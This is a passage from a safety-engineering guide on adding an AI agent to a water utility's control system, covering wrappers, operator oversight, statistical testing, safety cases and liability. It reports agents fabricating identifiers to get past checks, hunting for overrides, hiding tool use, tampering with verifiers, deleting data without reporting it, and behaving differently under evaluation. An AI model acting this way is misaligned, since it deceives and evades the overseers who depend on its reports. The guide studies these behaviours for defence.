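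### The wrapper is another retrofit

The utility's system was designed without the gateways, monitors and trips that form a wrapper around the AI. The wrapper therefore belongs in the affected area and needs its own hazard analysis. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applied STPA to a planned flight test in which run-time assurance would stop an aircraft flown by a neural network from hitting the one beside it. The plan also left extra space between the aircraft so that a safety pilot could recover if the run-time assurance failed.

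A wrapper can do harm by intervening when it shouldn't. A monitor that checks the plant every minute makes about 526,000 checks a year. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, it takes control from the agent about once a week, and each handover disturbs the pumps. Staff may then be tempted to switch the monitor off, as Uber did with the Volvo's factory braking.

A range check can also block an action that the plant needs. During a large fire, the fire service may need more water than the utility ever pumps on a normal day, and a check based on normal days would block the extra pumping. The utility has to look for such cases in its emergency procedures before it sets the limits.

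Agents don't always respond well when an action is blocked, either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of agents that handled customer transactions. Safety software blocked up to 94% of their unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some made up user identifiers to get past an identity check, or found another unsafe route after the software had blocked one. This is a single study and needs repeating. In another study the paper reviews, software that steered the model to a permitted action, instead of only blocking the forbidden one, raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its success rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. The utility's gateway should therefore give the agent a permitted next step, such as stopping and calling a planner.

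The wrapper's rules can also be wrong. A language model can turn written safety requirements into formal rules that a program can enforce, but those rules may not match what the requirements mean. Dantas and colleagues tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on the related task of translating descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. They report that it produced valid code 96.1% of the time but captured the intended meaning only 24.8% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but an engineer who knows the plant should still check each rule, because a rule that protects the wrong thing is hard to notice when it runs without errors.

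Operators will sometimes need to override the wrapper, as in the fire. The override should record who used it and switch itself off after a set time. It also has to be inaccessible to the agent. Otherwise, an agent whose command has just been refused might search every file its account can open, find the override and use it.

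## Check that people can still run the combined system

An override or fallback controller is useful only if the operator on duty can find it and knows what it does. A fallback controller may also need someone to supervise it at short notice. A retrofit often keeps the same staff but changes what they have to know. Their training, procedures and habits, and many of their displays, come from the old system.

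Designers tend to assume that a competent person will react correctly, as Boeing did with the pilots of the 737 MAX. But in 2017 the crew of an American destroyer had about three minutes to work out what a new set of controls was doing.

### The USS John S. McCain

The McCain entered service in 1994. In 2016 the US Navy replaced the ship's traditional steering and speed controls with touch screens. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the case for the news organisation ProPublica, report that the new system was meant to let as few as three sailors run a bridge that had sometimes needed a dozen or more.

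The captain soon distrusted the system. In August 2017 alone it raised 63 alerts, most of them about the steering. He often ran it in a backup mode for more direct control. In the normal mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button to transfer steering from one to the other. In backup mode, sailors at any station could take over the steering without the other station's agreement, so that the crew could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. According to Miller and colleagues, neither the captain nor the Navy clearly understood the danger this created.

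On 21 August the ship approached the crowded Singapore Strait before dawn. The captain ordered backup mode at 4:36 a.m. At about 5:19 he saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time, so he told a sailor at the next station, the lee helm, to take over the speed. Somebody also transferred the steering without realising it.

The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to stay on course. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the transfer centred the rudder and the ship began to drift left. At 5:20:39 the helmsman called out that he had lost steering. Both sailors' screens showed which station had control, but only in a small box, in green text a little larger than ordinary print.

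Before the transfer, one control slowed both propellers together. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, explains that moving the speed control to another station also separated the propellers' controls, and that the sailor there had to link them again. When the captain ordered a lower speed, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. The right one stayed at the power for 20 knots for another 68 seconds, which made the ship turn left faster. The captain later recalled staring at an indicator that showed the rudder at zero while the ship turned.

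The helm and the aft steering station, at the back of the ship, each had a red emergency button that gave control of the steering to that station. Many of the crew believed that either button sent control to the back of the ship. When an officer ordered the aft station to take over, sailors pressed the button in both places, and steering went aft, returned to the bridge and went aft again within half a minute. At 5:23:58 the tanker Alnic MC struck the McCain's side. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

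The steering had worked throughout. The NTSB found that pressing the button at the helm when steering seemed to fail would probably have avoided the collision, according to the findings reprinted in PassageMaker. The Swissair pilots were similarly mistaken about a cabin-bus switch, but their switch no longer did what they expected, whereas the McCain's button worked as designed.

Investigators found serious gaps in training. The chief petty officer who taught the crew to use the system had received an hour's instruction at most. Several sailors on watch had come from another ship with different controls, and the helmsman had steered the McCain alone only six times before. The written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations, so a sailor could have followed them and still made the same mistake.

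In its 2017 report, the Navy blamed the crew's poor knowledge, preparation and seamanship. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as the Navy's weak oversight, which led to the poor training and procedures. The NTSB also found that the touch-screen design had made the operators' errors more likely. A Navy spokesman later said that the system had not played a major role.

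The Navy's later decisions fit the NTSB's view better. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that the Navy chose to fit physical throttles to every destroyer with this system, after sailors requested them more than anything else in surveys. A sailor can see and feel when two levers are in different positions. An internal review had already criticised designers for adding automation to save money without considering "operators who are trained and proficient in operating legacy equipment". Better training might still have prevented this collision, but it would have had to make up for a display that hid the information the crew most needed.

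### Order entry at two children's hospitals

The McCain's crew could see that something was wrong, but when a retrofit slows down routine work, the harm may appear only in statistics. In October 2002 the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh installed a commercial system, meant to reduce errors, in which doctors order drugs and tests on a computer. MDedge, a medical news service, cites a study from the hospital that found a significant reduction in injuries caused by medication.

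Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, looked at deaths instead. They studied children transferred from other hospitals, who often need treatment at once. Mortality rose from 2.80% (39 of 1,394) before implementation to 6.57% (36 of 548) afterward. At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died. After adjusting for other factors that affect mortality, the researchers estimated the odds of death were 3.28 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

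*Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) gives the reasons Carcillo suspected. Writing an order by hand took seconds, but ordering through the new system could take 10 to 20 clicks for a child arriving in intensive care. The doctor could not enter another order while a pharmacist was working on one. Nurses could previously take urgent drugs from a machine near the bed, but now had to wait for the computer order.

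Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) report in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* that a Seattle hospital then installed the same system and saw no such rise.

| | Pittsburgh | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Patients studied | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 2,533 intensive-care admissions, 284 of them transfers |
| Period | 13 months before, 5 after | 13 months before, 13 after |
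| Mortality before | 2.80% | 4.22% |
| Mortality after | 6.57% | 3.46% (not a significant change) |
| Preparation | Installed throughout the hospital in six days | Learned from Pittsburgh's problems first |

Seattle prepared by addressing what had gone wrong. Leaders from the two hospitals reviewed the problems together beforehand, according to PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (2011). Seattle used standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way to get emergency drugs outside the system, and stressed that doctors and nurses should still talk face to face.

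The studies can't establish that preparation saved lives. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, collected the views of seven experts, who considered the two studies "almost non-comparable". The Pittsburgh study included only transferred children, who made up just 11% of the Seattle study. Mortality among transferred children in Seattle fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, which works out at 12 deaths among 125 children before and 10 among 159 after. With numbers that small, a few more or fewer deaths would have changed the result.

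A before-and-after study can show that an outcome changed around the time of the retrofit, but something else may have changed too. Pittsburgh's five months with the new system fell mostly in autumn and winter, when children catch more respiratory infections, while the 13 months before covered every season. Adjusting for how ill each child was reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Introducing a system in one ward at a time, in random order, would give a fairer comparison, because wards with and without the system could be compared during the same winter.

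Later results also varied. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* found no significant change in mortality among critically ill patients older than 12, but cites another children's hospital where mortality fell by 20%. So the Pittsburgh figures don't prove that the software killed children, and they aren't a basis for predicting what an AI agent would do. Still, they show why an owner has to measure the outcome that matters. A hospital that had counted only medication injuries would have recorded a success despite the rise in deaths.

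### People who approve an agent's actions

Operators of a system with an AI agent often have the new job of approving what the agent proposes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. This arrangement depends on people noticing mistakes. They may miss them, because *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a well-known tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it.

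Recent experiments with agents support that doubt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites one in which 36 people supervised an agent that wrote software. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A dispatcher would make the same mistake by confirming that every field in a work order was filled in without phoning to ask whether the standby pump runs.

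Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent's work. With the usual display, a long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers designed a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed, so an owner who judged the new display by asking its users would have been misled.

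An agent's past record probably also affects how carefully people check its work, though the clearest recent experiment used AI reviewers. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs drafted by another AI. The researchers told it how often to expect errors and gave it a tool for looking up the true figures. In 96% of reviews it made either nine lookups or none, and it switched from nine to none somewhere between an expected error rate of 5% and one of 2%. When it made a single lookup, it caught about a third of the planted errors. People may well reduce their checking more gradually, but they also have less reason to check when they expect few errors.

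In the earlier example of the invented utility, ten unsafe settings a year got past the range check, among 50,000 tasks. A reviewer who looked at everything would see an unsafe setting about every five weeks, after approving some 5,000 harmless ones. If a better model reduced the ten to one, the reviewer would see only one a year and might have stopped looking by then.

Workload also depends on which agent the owner buys, and average accuracy predicts it poorly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 50,000 tasks a year, the difference is 4,800 reviews.

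None of these experiments measured how a tired operator's catch rate falls as requests arrive faster. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods, and that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions apply to reviewing actions. An owner therefore can't take a catch rate from the literature and has to measure the rate for its own operators.

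### Tests with real operators

The people in the test should resemble the people who will do the job, including the least prepared. The engineers who installed the addition are the worst choice because they know what every control does. On the McCain, a fair test would have included a sailor who had just arrived from another ship. The NTSB recommended that helmsmen show they can perform every function of the system, including transfers of control. The Navy now requires captains to certify that their crews can perform these transfers.

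The workload should be realistic as well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests slipping known errors into the requests sent to reviewers for approval, with requests arriving at the rate reviewers face in service, and counting how many errors they catch. The planted requests must not reach the real equipment if somebody approves them. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Adding a few each week improves the estimate over time and gives reviewers a reason to keep looking.

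If the catch rate falls as reviewers' workload rises, the same paper recommends limiting the number of requests each reviewer handles and pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed that limit. Low-risk actions that staff can reverse may not need a person's approval, which leaves reviewers more time for other requests.

The owner should also switch the AI off at a bad moment, without warning the operator. A planned shutdown on a quiet morning mainly tests whether people can follow instructions. During an emergency, they must first notice that the AI has stopped, then find out what it has already done.

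Manual skills need a separate test some months after the AI is introduced. In the first week, operators still have the skills they had been using daily, so a good result is weak evidence of how they will perform over the following year. An operator who hasn't set a pump by hand since spring may still know the theory but have forgotten which screen to open. Operators are more likely to keep these skills if they still do some of the work themselves. At a plant with 12 operators, each could run the pumps by hand for one shift a month.

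Finally, staff need a stop control that works and that they understand. Before the exercise, the tester can ask each operator what the control does and who will be in charge after they press it. Asking this on the McCain would probably have been enough to expose the confusion about the red button. Operators also need permission to use the stop control without first proving that the AI is wrong.

### The water utility's night shift

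The invented utility has one operator in the control room at night and an engineer on call. The agent can write work orders and change pump settings, and the operator has to approve anything unusual. The utility tries three of the tests on a copy of the system. The results are also invented.

The utility tests the operator's workload by replaying the night of a burst main. The agent submits 30 requests in an hour, while the phone rings and alarms come in. Checking a request properly takes three minutes, so the operator would need 90 minutes to check them all. She gets through all 30 in the hour and approves three of the four errors that the tester planted, including one that takes a standby pump out of service. Telling her to be more careful wouldn't fix this, because she doesn't have enough time. The utility sets a limit of ten requests an hour, which take half her time to check. The agent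 has to hold back routine jobs, and urgent requests above the limit go to the engineer on call.

The second test uses the earlier example in which the agent stops at 1 a.m. and the tank overflows at 4 a.m. unless somebody acts. The tester has also disabled the automatic fallback to see whether the operator can manage without it. The agent's screen still shows the last readings, and the operator takes 70 minutes to notice that they haven't changed. He spends another 25 minutes finding the manual procedure and stopping the pumps. He finishes 85 minutes before the tank would have overflowed, but if the water had started half as far from the top, it would have overflowed five minutes before he finished. The utility adds an alarm that sounds when the agent has sent no data for two minutes, and keeps a printed copy of the procedure beside the pump controls.

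The third test covers the stop button. The operator finds it in ten seconds, and it cuts both the agent's mobile connection and its route through the office network. But the water target keeps rising, because the gateway's rate limit is still phasing in an increase that the agent requested an hour earlier. The button also has to cancel the rest of that increase, and the main screen has to show in large letters that the old level switches now control the pumps.

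## Test the combination and argue that it is safe

The control-room exercises found faults within hours. Showing that few faults remain takes much longer, and the utility has no record of the combination yet that could save time. Its control system has run for about 245,000 hours since 1998, but the agent sent it no commands in that time. The agent's model scores well on benchmarks, none of which included the utility's pumps.

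### What older evidence can contribute

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only from an identical system in identical conditions, as Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. They consider this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. After such a change, the old record is still relevant, but less so, and it is hard to say by how much.

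*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) covers a simpler case, in which new software takes over the same job in the same conditions and its owner thinks it is better. Suppose the old version fails on a fraction *p* of demands, and the owner has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse. The most cautious estimate of the new version's failure rate is then 1 − *c*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *c* is 90%, the estimate is about 10%. Nearly all of that comes from the owner's 10% doubt, because nobody knows how much worse the new version would be if it were worse, and a cautious assessor has to allow for the possibility that it would fail on every demand.

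An owner can't simply start from the old version's record, even if they are certain that the new version is no worse. Suppose there was a 90% chance that the old version failed once in 100,000 demands and a 10% chance that it failed once in 100. A test of 1,000 demands without a failure would nearly rule out the higher rate, leaving an expected failure rate of about 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the new version has the same odds, but its developers have improved the bad case from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. In that case, it would still have a 37% chance of passing the same test. The new version's expected failure rate after passing is therefore about 1 in 20,000, five times the old version's, even though it is no worse in either case.

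The utility can't even assume that its agent is no worse than what came before, because the agent takes over work from people and fails in different ways. Salako and colleagues list six grounds for a claim of "no worse", and one of them applies to the wrapper around the agent. If an independent monitor can only stop actions, any unsafe action that gets past it is one the agent would have taken anyway, so the monitored agent is no worse than the unmonitored one, apart from a small chance that the monitor itself does harm. This doesn't establish how either compares with the planners.

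The host's record still shows how often each kind of task comes up, which the utility needs to know for realistic tests, and how often planners made serious mistakes, which gives the agent a standard to beat. It also remains good evidence about parts outside the affected area. Combining it with new test results in a single calculation is harder. Popov points out in *Bayesian Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems* that the assessor would first have to specify how the components' failure probabilities depend on one another, and that many of these dependencies are counterintuitive.

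### The rule of three

Suppose the agent takes an unsafe action in a fraction *p* of its tasks, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without an unsafe action is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one unsafe action more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

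A rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean five unsafe actions a year at the utility. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, testers need the agent to complete about 30,000 tasks without an unsafe action. If it takes one unsafe action in *n* tasks, the upper bound on the rate becomes about 4.74/*n*, the rate at which there is a 5% chance of seeing one or none.

| Unsafe actions during the test | Tasks needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Time at 50,000 tasks a year |
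|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 7 months |
| 1 | 47,400 | 11 months |
| 2 | 63,000 | 15 months |
| 3 | 77,500 | 19 months |

A good agent can easily fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. The utility should decide in advance how many failures it will allow, because any agent will eventually pass if the count restarts after each failure. Even extending the test from 30,000 to 47,400 tasks after one failure raises the chance that an agent exactly at the limit will pass from 5% to nearly 8%.

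The utility also has to decide whether to count unsafe settings that get past the reviewer or only accidents. In the earlier example with three layers of protection, eight unsafe settings a year got past the range check and the reviewer, or 1 in 6,250. That system would almost certainly fail the 30,000-task test, although the trip kept accidents down to one about every 12 years. Counting only accidents would make the system look better, but the utility would have to wait decades for enough data.

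### What breaks the calculation

The rule assumes that each task is a separate trial. Two hundred complaints about one burst main are closer to one trial than to 200. If tasks come in groups of ten with a shared cause, and the agent handles each group entirely well or entirely badly, 30,000 tasks count as only 3,000 trials and the bound rises to 1 in 1,000. Some methods for conventional software don't need this assumption, including the one in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), but ten similar tasks still provide less information than ten different ones.

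Test results also apply only while conditions stay the same. A test from April to October includes no frozen pipes. Small changes in an agent's instructions can matter as much as the weather. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that he was evaluating "your ability" at chess, and it used a chess engine without disclosing this in all 20 games. When he added a definition of "your own ability" that stressed the model's own thinking, it used the engine in none of five games. Five games are too few to show that the model has stopped doing this, but the difference is large enough to show that a failure rate measured under one set of instructions cannot be assumed to hold under another.

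A test may include few rare, dangerous situations. If burst mains account for 1% of tasks, a test of 30,000 includes only 300 of them, and a clean result shows only that the failure rate during bursts is below 1 in 100. The utility can include more of these tasks in the test. If half of the 30,000 involved burst mains, a clean result would show that the failure rate during bursts is below 1 in 5,000. Salako and colleagues show that a failure rate measured under these harsher conditions is a cautious estimate for ordinary service, provided the tasks the owner thought were harder really are.

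A simple count also treats all failures alike. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them negligible and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. These are unverified reports from people who chose to post them, so the percentages don't apply to the utility. The utility should still set a separate limit for severe failures.

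Testing also depends on someone noticing each failure. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a test in which Meta asked AI models to find the cheating in 169 records of agents doing research. The records averaged 264 commands, and typically only one was a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds because some cheating may go unnoticed. If the utility's reviewers notice only half of all unsafe actions, finding none in 30,000 tasks shows that the rate is below 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000.

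An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. If an agent is more careful during tests, more test tasks won't reveal how it behaves in service. The utility can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from real records, and can check whether the agent behaves differently once the work is real.

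### How reliable current agents are

In December 2026, the AI security firm Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of its safety tests. In its cheating test, agents do ordinary tasks that offer an improper shortcut, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Scores for the 20 models ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example that could occur in any company. An agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

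The sample is small, since the scenarios cover 11 environments and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even a score of zero would not be enough for the utility. Repeats of one scenario are not independent, so the evidence is closer to 25 trials than to 125, and finding no cheating in 25 trials is compatible with a rate as high as 11%. The scores are more useful for comparing models, since each scenario contains a temptation to cheat and most work orders don't.

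The ranking of models depends on the hazard. Google's newest models scored worse than OpenAI's on cheating but were among the best at resisting planted instructions. Anyone who can write in the utility's notes field can also try many times to plant instructions. In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding within about 230 attempts.

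*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks that required several software tools and gave them chances to skip a verification step or tamper with the function that checked the result. Simple changes to the environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. An owner can therefore reduce cheating a lot by closing shortcuts, without waiting for a better model. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so the utility should test its agent on difficult work orders as well as routine ones.

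The closest public test to the utility's business software is probably τ-Bench, in which agents handle customer transactions in simulated company systems. In the study of blocked actions that Dantas and colleagues review, which used τ-Bench, agents seldom finished a task both safely and correctly. This was measured by the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks completed correctly without breaking a safety rule. The utility should report this rate alongside its count of unsafe actions, because an agent can avoid unsafe actions by doing nothing.

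Testing what a model writes is a poor substitute for testing what it does. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark on which 16 agents, now outdated, scored 68.4% for safe content but only 30.4% for safe behaviour. The evidence on agents is also thin. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main findings in their review the lowest grade for certainty, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

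### Five stages of testing

The utility can collect its own evidence in stages, starting with those that can do no harm.

In a replay, the agent works through last year's tasks and the utility compares its orders with the planners'. This takes days instead of months and reveals misread notes and mixed-up pump numbers. The utility has to hide from the agent everything that happened after each task arrived, because the work-order software also contains the planner's answer. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this kind of leak "solution contamination". Söhnlein and Saglietti, who assess software from its operating records, look for sequences of runs whose behaviour doesn't depend on what came before and select a representative sample of them. The utility can do something similar by starting the agent afresh for each task. But a replay can't show the consequences of the agent's decisions.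 If the agent postpones a repair that the planner ordered at once, the utility can't tell from the old records whether the pump would have failed.

A simulation can show consequences, and it can include burst mains, stuck gauges and planted notes without endangering anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which language models simulated entire cybersecurity exercises, so nothing the model being tested did could reach a real computer. AISI switched off the filters that normally block attacks to see what the model would attempt. GPT-6 Astra made unapproved attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, so a newer version is not always safer. However, a simulation contains only what its builders knew about. A simulator built from the drawings of the Washington Metro's track circuits would have left out the false signal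 at Fort Totten.

Next, the agent can run alongside the planners. It receives live data, including the gaps and mistakes in current records, and drafts orders that nobody carries out. Where its draft differs from the planner's order, a third person should judge both without knowing who wrote which. At the normal rate of work, this stage takes seven months to reach 30,000 tasks. The stage can't show how crews interpret the agent's orders, or whether dispatchers become less careful once they trust the agent.

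A limited release puts the agent's orders into effect, perhaps at one site and only for jobs that staff can easily reverse. If it covers 5% of the work, it produces 2,500 tasks a year, and a year without failures would show a failure rate below about 1 in 830. The release is mainly useful for finding interactions that nobody predicted, so the utility should avoid choosing its newest site with its best records, where the agent is least likely to have problems.

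Full use is the only stage that includes everything, but the public bears the risk of whatever the earlier stages missed. The utility should keep counting unsafe actions and decide in advance how many would make it stop using the agent. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of three or more unsafe actions in the first month would be less than 1%, so three would be a good reason to disconnect the agent and investigate.

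### A safety case for the combination

Test results are useful for a decision when they support an argument. The main claim in the utility's safety case might be that injuries and supply failures are no more likely when this version of the agent writes work orders, with six permitted commands and the present safeguards, than when planners wrote them. Six smaller claims support the main claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
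|---|---|---|
| The utility knows what the old system relies on and what the agent can affect | Assumption register and tracing, with checks on the real equipment | Staff who knew about an assumption may have retired |
| The list of hazards is complete enough | STPA with planners, crews and operators | Another team might find different hazards |
| The agent can use only its six commands | Attempts to get round the gateway with every known account | There may be a forgotten password in an old file |
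| The software refuses any order that would leave a site without a working pump | Tests of the rule in every combination of pump states | The software may have incorrect records of which pumps work |
| Staff can notice mistakes and take over | Unannounced exercises at realistic workloads | Skills may fade after the exercises |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks produce an unsafe order that gets past the safeguards | 30,000 tasks alongside the planners, plus simulated emergencies | Tasks may be related, and reviewers may miss failures |

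Each claim supports the safety argument only if the others are also true. For example, a good result for the last claim means little if the list of hazards omits a kind of unsafe order. Doubts about the claims also add up, so if the utility is 95% sure of each one, it may be only 70% sure that all six are true.

The fourth claim is the easiest to support strongly, because the rule is simple enough that it may have no faults. Popov's *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* examines how to assess a pair of programs when one of them is probably perfect. Suppose the utility is 99% sure that the rule is free of faults and assumes that a faulty rule would stop nothing. Dangerous orders are then expected to get through at a hundredth of the rate at which the agent writes them. This average combines a 99% chance that none get through with a 1% chance that all do, so further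 checks on the rule may be more useful than further tests of the agent. Checks on the rule won't help with the incorrect records, which still need the operator's check on the standby pump.

### When the safety case justifies a decision already made

Critics of safety cases object that people often write them after the decision to go ahead. By then the organisation has bought the agent and announced the savings, and the writers look for evidence that the agent is safe. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft went wrong this way, because the people who prepared it already believed the aircraft was safe. A tidy table of claims can worsen the problem by making weak evidence look rigorous.

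Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, would keep safety cases but make them more demanding. They want authors to state their confidence in each claim, deal openly with bias in their judgements, and match the rigour of the argument to the stakes of the decision as well as to how critical the system is. They report that no accidents of modern aircraft came from failures to check that a system met its requirements. The requirements themselves had failed to deal with a hazard. A reviewer with one day for the utility's safety case should therefore probably spend it on the list of hazards instead of the statistics.

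In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao instead objects that safety cases are handmade documents that describe a system at one moment. Zhao proposes a "living" case, in which software links each claim to its evidence and to an exact version of a component, and blocks any release that breaks the rules. This would help keep the utility's evidence up to date, but it wouldn't prevent bias, because people would still choose the claims. The rules for combining evidence also need care. In one example, a combination of two models gets the lower of their robustness scores. Zhao calls this conservative, but a retrofit can be less safe than either of its parts.

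The simplest protection is to write down the claims, the pass marks and the definition of a failure before testing starts, and to have someone who gains nothing from the agent's approval argue against approving it. In the invented utility's trial, the agent completes 26,000 tasks alongside the planners without drafting an unsafe order. It then drafts one that would take a site's main pump out of service while the standby is dismantled, and the software allows it because nobody recorded that the standby was unavailable. The manager who bought the agent argues that this was a record-keeping error and that the dispatcher would have noticed. But the rules written beforehand count any unsafe draft that the software allows as a failure, whatever the cause, so the trial has to run to 47,400 tasks and takes about four months longer than planned.

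## Settle who answers for the combined system

At least four organisations contributed to the unsafe order in the invented utility's trial. The AI developer can point out that its model read the records correctly. The maker of the work-order software can show that its rule worked on the data it had. The integrator, which connected the agent to the old systems, followed the utility's specification. The utility's crew forgot to record that the standby pump was in pieces. Even if all of this is true, none of the four could have shown beforehand that the combined system was safe.

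| Party | What it usually knows | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the host system | Design limits and original tests | What owners have connected since |
| AI developer | The model's training, known weaknesses and coming changes | What each customer lets the model do |
| Integrator | The connections and permissions | How the model works inside, and how staff use it after handover |
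| Operator | Daily use, faults and workarounds | Most of the design data for both the host and the AI |

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems that arise when AI makes decisions affecting safety. A "responsibility gap" exists when nobody can be held responsible for a dangerous outcome, and a "liability gap" exists when it is hard to assign the legal consequences to anyone. Lawmakers can narrow both gaps by naming a responsible party, but that party may lack the evidence it needs.

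### The FAA's answer in 2001

Aviation has a fairly clear rule for who answers for a combined system. Two of the orders that followed the Swissair crash, both from August 2001, covered entertainment systems that flight crews might be unable to switch off in an emergency (Federal Register, 2001). The systems were installed on two versions of the Boeing 767. Two firms other than Boeing, JAMCO America and Flight Structures, held the supplemental type certificates (STCs) for the installations.

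A commenter on each proposal asked the FAA to require a fix from Boeing instead of one from the STC holder. The request seemed reasonable, because a single Boeing fix would have kept the 767s alike for pilots and mechanics. The commenter also argued that the entertainment system had not changed how the aircraft distributed power.

The FAA replied that it had. The installers had changed wiring and reassigned several circuit breakers, and anyone designing a fix had to know about those changes. The data belonged to the STC holder, so the FAA could not assume that Boeing had them. The STC holder was responsible for correcting unsafe conditions in what it had installed.

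The holders had already worked out their fixes. For the JAMCO installation, the FAA estimated three hours' work and $80 in parts, for a total of $260 per aircraft. A manufacturer without the drawings would first have had to find out what had been installed.

The rule works because the party with the duty also has the data about the change. It would work less well if that party went out of business or lost its records. With an AI agent, the data are split from the start, because the integrator knows the connections but only the developer knows much about the model.

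### Machinery: a new hazard and a new safeguard

The European Union also tends to put the duty on whoever makes the change, but its laws define the change differently. For machines, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) treats anyone who makes a "substantial modification" as the manufacturer. That person must ensure the machine meets current requirements, carry out the relevant assessment and declare on their sole responsibility that it conforms. If the change affects the safety of only one machine in a larger assembly, the duties cover only that machine. People who modify a machine for their own non-professional use are exempt.

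A modification is substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

- It happens after the machine has gone on sale or into use, by physical or digital means.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

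The last condition makes the definition much narrower. Software can create a serious new hazard without being a substantial modification, if the remedy is a new procedure or a device that doesn't change the safety control system. Whoever makes the change also has an incentive to conclude that a procedure is enough.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. According to IBF Solutions, a correction moved the date from 14 January.

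### The AI Act: a new purpose

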